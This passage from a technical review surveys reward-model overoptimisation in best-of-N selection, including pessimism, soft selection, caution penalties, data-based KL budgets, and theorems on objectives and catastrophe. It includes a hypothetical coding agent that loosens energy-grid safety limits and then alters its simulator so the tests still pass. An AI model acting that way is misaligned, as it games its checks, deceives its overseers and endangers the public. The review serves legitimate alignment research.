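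Huang and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a shortfall below about a quarter of ε√C. With ε = 0.01 and C = 20, that limit is 0.011. The grader might be wrong about exactly the outputs that the target policy prefers, and no selection method can detect this.

Their bound on the shortfall for best-of-N has two parts. The first, roughly C/N, shrinks with more candidates because a good one is more likely to be among them. The second, ε√N, grows with N, where ε is the grader's root-mean-square error. Since selection makes no output more than N times likelier, the mean squared error among winners is at most Nε², so their average error is at most ε√N. If ε is 0.05, the average overestimate can reach 0.2 with 16 candidates and 1 with 400.

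Balancing the two parts gives a best possible guarantee that shrinks like ε^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. Making the grader's error 1,000 times smaller improves this guarantee only 100 times, while the theoretical limit improves 1,000 times. Huang and colleagues constructed cases where best-of-N does this badly. With a well-tuned N, it comes close to the theoretical limit under a stricter coverage condition, which bounds the target's density ratio on every output instead of on average.

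Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, penalises chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL when a few outputs become far likelier. The ideal distribution gives each output a density ratio of

max(0, (score − c) / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and the cut-off c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program draws N outputs and uses their scores to estimate c. It then draws a second batch and accepts each output with a probability proportional to this ratio, returning the first it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more unselected draw.

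With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.55. The method gives no probability to the bottom 55% of outputs, and above that the density ratio rises in a straight line to 4.5. Further sampling only brings the program closer to this distribution. The next table compares several rules on the u − u^25 example, with ranks as scores and each rule at its best setting. Soft selection and pessimism are given as many candidates as they need. The last row is a quantilizer, which picks at random from a fixed top share of outputs.

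| Rule | Setting | Largest density ratio | Average true reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Soft best-of-N | λ = 6 | 6.0 | 0.65 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 5.8 samples on average | 5.8 | 0.65 |
| Best-of-N | N = 5 | 5.0 | 0.67 |
| Inference-time pessimism | β = 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.69 |
| Quantilizer | top 28% | 3.6 | 0.72 |

The rules that put the least weight on the top-ranked samples do best here because all of this grader's errors are among those samples. Sharper selection would do better with a grader that was reliable there. The differences between well-tuned rules are also small compared with the quality lost by choosing N badly, since best-of-64 scores 0.27.

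The guarantee for inference-time pessimism matches the theoretical limit up to a constant and doesn't weaken as N grows. But it requires choosing β from ε and C, which a developer usually doesn't know. Quality can still decline as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, while their method's didn't fall.

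### The case for smoothing

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, which appeared at ICLR in 2026, gives a theoretical argument for soft selection. It assumes that the grader score and true reward are bounded. The bound on soft best-of-N's shortfall contains an error term and a term for selecting too gently:

log(C) / λ

where 1/C is the base policy's probability of producing one of the truly best outputs. For small λ, the error term depends on something close to the grader's ordinary mean squared error. As λ grows, large errors count for more, and for best-of-N the term depends on the largest error on any output.

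A moderate λ can therefore give a smaller bound than best-of-N when the grader has a few very large errors, but best-of-N has the smaller bound when the grader makes no errors. The gentleness term can be substantial, such as 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1 when λ is 10 and the best outputs appear once in 100 draws.

A lower upper bound on the shortfall doesn't prove that the shortfall is smaller, because the actual values could lie anywhere below the two bounds. The workshop version of *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* therefore includes an experiment. A one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model answered prompts from a data set designed to expose unsafe behaviour, and a language-model judge's scores served as the true reward. With a weak grader, quality declined at large N, and soft selection reduced the decline. This supports the direction of the effect the theory predicts, but the best λ depends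 on how bad the grader is.

### Best-of-N judged by win rate

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defends best-of-N against the charge that it is inherently inferior. The paper notes that, in practice, well-tuned best-of-N mostly either gave better results than the pessimistic method, which Block had also worked on, or matched it with fewer samples.

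Sriraman and Block measured the grader by how often it disagrees with the true ranking of two random outputs from the base policy, and measured success by win rate. They argued that the earlier theory had measured the wrong things. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, so people may never supply a numerical true reward. Squared error also changes when a developer multiplies every score by ten, even though best-of-N would still pick the same output.

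Best-of-N with a well-chosen N has been proved optimal for win rate when the grader's pairwise error is small. Suppose a grader ranks all outputs correctly except the worst 1 in 1,000, which it scores highest. It disagrees with the true ranking on only about 0.2% of random pairs, but the choice of N still matters. Best-of-31, with a KL divergence of 2.47 nats from the base policy, beats a fresh draw from that policy 94% of the time, while best-of-1,000 beats it only 37% of the time.

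To remove this decline, Sriraman and Block proposed a variant that penalises the *E_M-divergence*:

Σ max(0, p_selected(y) − M · p_base(y))

The sum is zero if no output becomes more than M times as likely, so the penalty applies to the same ratio that quantilizers limit. With suitable tuning, the variant is also optimal for win rate, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. They also showed that the pessimistic method can do arbitrarily worse than this variant on win rate.

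These results are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues because the two papers measure different quantities. A slightly worse answer and a disastrous one lower win rate equally. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss in expected true reward. A developer who worries about rare but severe failures needs the expected reward, or a direct limit on harm, even if win rate is the better measure of everyday quality.

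### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

The penalties above depend on how much selection raises an output's probability, and they are the same for outputs with equal scores. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lowered the scores of individual outputs that look unfamiliar. Their method, *caution*, reverses a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for exploring situations it can't yet predict.

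A reward model turns each answer into a list of internal numbers before it calculates a score. The researchers trained a small second network to predict those numbers for typical answers from the base policy. The program subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from each candidate's score, which usually penalises unusual answers more because the network tends to predict their numbers poorly. It then picks the candidate with the highest adjusted score. Training the second network requires prompts and sampled answers but no human labels.

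Caution was tested with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the OASST grader and up to 512 candidates. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics than GSM8K, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning.

| Benchmark | Selection by | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | grader | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | familiarity only | 81.3% | 80.3% |
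| GSM8K | grader with caution | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | grader | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | familiarity only | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| MATH-500 | grader with caution | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | grader | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | familiarity only | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | grader with caution | 18.5% | 11.0% |

Caution kept most of the gain on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues describe its accuracy there as rising steadily with N, but in their results it fell 1.5 points from its peak. On the other two benchmarks, using the unfamiliarity penalty alone worked better than combining it with the grader's scores. The penalty was useful there, but the grader's scores made selection worse.

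All three methods have the same best-of-N bound at N = 512, 5.24 nats, despite their very different accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard.

Some of the improvement may come from penalising unusual answer formats. In one example from the paper, the grader ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. The answer lacked the required final line, which typical answers contained, and caution moved it to 996th. Caution would be less useful against a common mistake, which would occur often enough to be familiar to the predictor. It could also reject a correct answer that uses an unusual approach.

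The larger predictors matched the reward model's internal numbers more closely but were less useful. Their accuracy at N = 512 was between 78.4% and 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the smaller ones, probably because a very good predictor also does well on unusual answers and so fails to flag them. The theoretical support is limited to a simplified model with a linear true reward, where caution's advantage over best-of-N grows at least in proportion to √(log N).

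An older approach was to train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by taking the lowest. Khalaf and colleagues list these *ensembles* among earlier remedies, and the title of one paper on them includes the claim that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble can expose an error that only some of its members make, but if every member overrates the same kind of answer, their agreement makes the inflated score look reliable.

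## Setting the budget by the amount of preference data

Every method described so far for finding the best N needs true scores for a sample of outputs. A developer without them still knows how many preference comparisons went into training the grader. Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of data too, but found no simple rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) concluded in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

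### The model and its bound

In the model, there is a large set of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from one bell curve with standard deviation s. For each prompt, a random share p of the responses is relevant. The training data are M pairs of responses, each labelled to show which has the higher true reward. Whoever chooses the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the later prompts. The base policy's choices don't depend on reward, so its average reward is the mean of the bell curve.

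Now take any other policy that can use all the comparisons and whose average KL divergence from the base policy is at most K nats. Its average true reward can exceed the base policy's by at most

gain ≤ s × √( 2 × min[ K, log(1 + 2pM) ] )

If K is the smaller of the two terms, this is the square-root bound for thin-tailed quantities. If the other term is smaller, the amount of data limits the bound, and a larger KL budget can't raise it.

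The proof of the data limit starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Because the rewards are independent, the labels give no information about a response that is in none of the pairs. Its expected reward stays at the mean, so choosing it adds nothing on average. Any gain must come from compared responses that are also relevant to the prompt, and there are at most 2pM of these on average.

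Let Z be the amount by which the best of them exceeds the mean, or zero if none does. The gain can't be larger than the average of Z. For any positive t, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − mean)) over the relevant compared responses, where R is a response's true reward. Each term in the sum averages exp(t²s²/2), so

average of exp(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM · exp(t²s²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²s²/2)

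Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + ts²/2

This is the expression from the earlier proof with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and choosing the best t gives the bound.

The argument gives the policy the exact reward of every compared response, which is far more information than the labels contain. The bound would therefore be the same if annotators provided perfect numerical scores. It depends only on how many relevant responses the data cover.

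| Comparisons, M | Budget in nats if p = 0.001 | If p = 0.01 | If p = 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 4,800 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 38,400 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 8.9 |
| 300,000 | 6.4 | 8.7 | 11.0 |

With p = 0.01, 600 comparisons support a budget of 2.6 nats, or best-of-34. With 300,000 comparisons, the budget is 8.7 nats, or roughly best-of-16,000. Doubling the data adds at most log 2, or 0.7 nats. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold raises the cap on the gain only from 2.3s to 4.2s.

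Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget of about log(pM). In their view, a lower budget gives up possible gains and a higher one risks overoptimisation.

### How much of the bound is achievable

To show that the bound is close to the best possible, Aouad and colleagues construct a favourable case. They take a small set of about √(2M) responses and compare every pair in it once, which reveals the complete ranking. The policy then draws a random group of up to e^K relevant responses from this set and returns the highest-ranked one. This policy is essentially best-of-N without repeated candidates.

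As K and the amount of relevant data grow, the gain in this case comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound. The gap is wider for realistic datasets. With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the dataset has 774 responses, about eight of which are relevant to any one prompt. Picking the best of eight gains about 1.4s, a third of the 4.2s bound.

The construction also uses a convenient base policy, which chooses only among compared responses whenever any are relevant. A language model, however, mostly writes responses that are in no dataset. If compared responses made up one in 1,000 of its relevant outputs, restricting a policy to them would take 6.9 nats, before any selection of the best. A budget of log(pM) could then be too small to achieve the gain the data support.

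The same upper bound holds when labels are noisy. The researchers assume that an annotator prefers response i to response j with probability

1 / ( 1 + exp( −(R_i − R_j)/β ) )

where a larger β means noisier labels. Their construction now ranks each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins, and the errors average out as the set grows. The proof guarantees this only for enormous datasets. If β equals s, its limit on the loss from misranking doesn't fall below s until there are about 10^70 comparisons. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the theorem can't predict when the noise stops mattering.

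### The experiment

As in Gao and colleagues' work, a gold reward model replaced human judges, in this case a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Nvidia's Nemotron series. The graders were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts that people had sent to a public chatbot-comparison site. The researchers sorted each prompt's responses into 300 pairs and trained graders on between 600 and 300,000 of the resulting comparisons.

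They then tested each grader on 128 other prompts, with 8,192 responses to each, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached at any N up to 8,192. They fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M) to the peaks from ten dataset sizes.

For the smallest grader with exact labels, √(log M) gave an R² of 0.992, where 1 would be a perfect fit. A curve proportional to √M gave 0.803, and a straight line in M gave 0.571. For the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter graders, √(log M) gave 0.989 and 0.972. The researchers didn't train any policies, but results were almost the same when they replaced best-of-N with a soft reweighting of all 8,192 responses, which approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

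The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M over this range, but it is much weaker evidence for √(log M). For the smallest grader, log M fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, and the difference was not statistically significant. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a graph of √(log M) against log M departs from a straight line by only about 4% of its total rise, so ten data points can barely distinguish the two. For the larger graders with exact labels, the tests did favour √(log M).

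In the runs with noisy labels, a third of the labels differed from the exact ones. The fits were looser, with an R² between 0.947 and 0.963, and for the smallest grader log M fitted slightly better than the square root of log M. The 97% to 99% range in the paper's abstract covers only the runs with exact labels. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy labels need more data before the predicted curve appears.

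### Testing the explanation

A good fit doesn't show that the model explains the result. Each training response appeared in only one pair. In the model, winning one comparison raises a response's expected reward by 0.56s, so no number of separate pairs could support a larger gain. The test responses were also new, and if their rewards were independent of those in the training data, no grader could have gained anything on them.

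The graders improved because networks generalise from one response to another, which the independence assumption rules out. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a rough measure of this generalisation, but they didn't measure it. They consider it unimportant to their analysis because it doesn't change the shape of the curve.

But p matters a great deal to a developer choosing N. With 300,000 comparisons, the N that matches the budget is about 1,600 if p is 0.001 and about 163,000 if p is 0.1. Inferring p from the N at which quality peaks would require the true scores that the method was meant to avoid, and those scores would give the best N directly.

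The larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest, with 300 comparisons per prompt. The improvement may therefore come mainly from training on more kinds of prompt. A developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might get a different curve.

The fits describe the maximum quality reached, but a budget depends on the K at which quality peaks, and the fits don't test whether that K grows like log(pM). If p were 0.01, the full dataset would support 8.7 nats, which the experiment couldn't have reached because the largest N tested has a K_N of 8.0 nats.

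The assumption that rewards are bell-shaped matters less, because the upper bound requires only thin tails. The gold scores for four test prompts did not fit the assumption, as they were all skewed towards low values.

### A cap that doesn't predict a decline

The theorem limits the gain from selection without implying that quality falls once selection passes the limit. The ideal grader in its proof shows no fall at all. This grader gives each response its *posterior mean*, the expected true reward given all the comparisons. For any policy that uses only the comparisons and the prompt,

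average true reward = average grader score

A policy that raises its average score from this grader raises its average true reward by the same amount. Both averages level off once the policy nearly always picks the best response that the data can identify, so exceeding the budget wastes candidates but does not lower the true reward.

The posterior mean gives an unfamiliar response an average score, but a trained network can give it a very high one, and best-of-N then selects it. Overoptimisation depends on how the trained grader differs from the ideal one, which M and p don't describe. The true quality of the selected responses could therefore peak at very different N for two graders trained on the same 300,000 comparisons.

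### How much an objective has to specify

Aouad and colleagues note that their model is close to one in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which concerns far more capable systems. In that paper, a designer fixes an objective in advance, and an agent that fully understands its environment then maximises that objective. The objective is *consequentialist*, meaning that it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brought them about.

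Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between two reference values. The first is the best average value a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or people's preferences. Their example is a robot controlled by an untrained network, which would fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The second is the value when a fully capable agent maximises an objective unrelated to what people want. They expect this to be far worse, because such an agent would rearrange the world for arbitrary ends.

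In one illustration, a coding agent runs the software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

Their main theorem gives the least information that the objective must contain about people's preferences if the agent is to stay above the threshold. Let v be the threshold on a scale where the best outcome scores 1, and let u be the value from an unrelated objective plus half its standard deviation. Let a be the *attainability* of outcomes, the highest chance that the agent could bring about any particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments. Then

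information ≥ (1/a) × [ v log(v/u) + (1−v) log( (1−v)/(1−u) ) ]

With v = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the expression in brackets is 1.6 nats, or 2.3 bits. If any particular outcome is attainable in only one environment in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits.

The factor 1/a arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose outcomes fall at random into a million groups and the environment makes only one group attainable. The agent will pick the highest-scoring outcome in that group. For the result to be safe on average, the objective has to rank a safe outcome first in most of the groups. Because the groups are independent, the information needed for each one adds up.

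A preference label contains at most one bit, so learning the objective from comparisons alone would take at least 2.3 million of them in this example. But reward models usually start from networks trained on large amounts of human writing, which also contains information about preferences. A grader with 4 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each can hold up to 64 billion bits, which is more than enough for this example. Marklund and colleagues suggest, however, that a system like the energy-grid agent might need millions or billions of terabytes. Nobody has measured a or u for a real system, so we can't use the theorem to tell which figure is closer.

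### The assumptions behind the theorem

The most important assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known categories and those in the same category are equally good. The factor then depends on how attainable a whole category is. They argue that it would still be very large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. This is less convincing for broad categories. Some way of keeping the power on is probably attainable in most environments, and if a category is attainable in half of them, the factor is at most 2.

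The theorem also assumes that the outcomes an agent can bring about are unrelated to what people value. Yet people have spent a long time making good outcomes easier to reach. A sequel, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), observes that past human activity makes the present state of the world informative about human preferences.

The sequel also replaces the two reference values. The researchers had come to see the unrelated-objective value as a problem because its meaning depends on what an agent with such an objective would achieve in a given environment. The new upper reference, the *baseline value*, is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The lower one, the *orthogonal value*, is the value of a course of events that is independent of human preferences and has the shortest description as a computer program. In Minecraft, for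 instance, a very short program could fill the world with random blocks, which would wipe out a carefully built city.

Performance V is *η-catastrophic*, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

In one example, the baseline value is 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a result of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. Knocking over a vase would bring performance below the baseline but would be η-catastrophic only for a tiny η.

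### Limited capability can be safe and useful

An objective that is dangerous at full strength can still help a weaker agent. Marklund and colleagues prove a result that they call Goldilocks' Law, about an agent that starts from the best uninformed policies and maximises

λ × (expected score) − KL divergence from the starting policies

They interpret λ as optimisation pressure. The solution multiplies each policy's probability by a factor proportional to exp(λ × score), the same form of weighting that soft best-of-N approaches for large N. According to the theorem, however little information the designer can provide, some objective and some λ above zero improve on the starting value. The only requirement is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

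The proof uses an objective equal to η times the true reward plus independent random noise, where η is now a small positive number. As λ rises from zero, the noise cancels out on average, and the true value initially improves at the rate

η × (average variance of true value among the starting policies)

If η is 0.1 and the variance is 1, setting λ to 0.1 raises the average true value by about 0.01. The theorem doesn't give the best λ or the largest gain. It also proves only that a suitable objective exists, so a particular trained grader may not be one.

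The earlier condition for a peak gives a closely similar result for best-of-N. Raising N slightly above 1 improves quality if true reward and log rank have a positive covariance among the base policy's outputs. Some of Khalaf and colleagues' trained graders failed even there, so small values of N need checking too.

### How far best-of-N fits

The agent in the catastrophe theorem chooses the best of all possible policies, which corresponds to best-of-N only as N goes to infinity. Repeated selection or retraining can bring a system closer to the theorem's conditions.

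The requirement also depends on the type of grader. A reward model that scores the text of an answer evaluates what the model did, and the theorem covers such objectives only if the text itself counts as the outcome. In that case, the share p of responses relevant to a prompt plays a role similar to attainability. With p = 0.01, the factor is 100, and the earlier example needs only 233 bits. The requirement becomes huge when the score depends on distant consequences that the agent can bring about only in particular environments.

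The starting policy also differs. In Marklund and colleagues' account, an uninformed policy is safe because it is too incompetent to do much harm. A language model is far more competent, so staying close to the base policy is only as safe as the base policy, as with quantilizers.

In Aouad and colleagues' model, by contrast, the base policy ignores reward, so its average reward is the same as that of a policy that maximises an unrelated score. A real base policy usually writes much better answers than such a policy would, and strong selection with a bad grader can lose that advantage.

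Both theories also assume that the information about preferences stays fixed as optimisation increases. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the objective as the agent acts, for example by letting it ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Wolf and colleagues did a simple version of this by collecting new comparisons between rounds of training.
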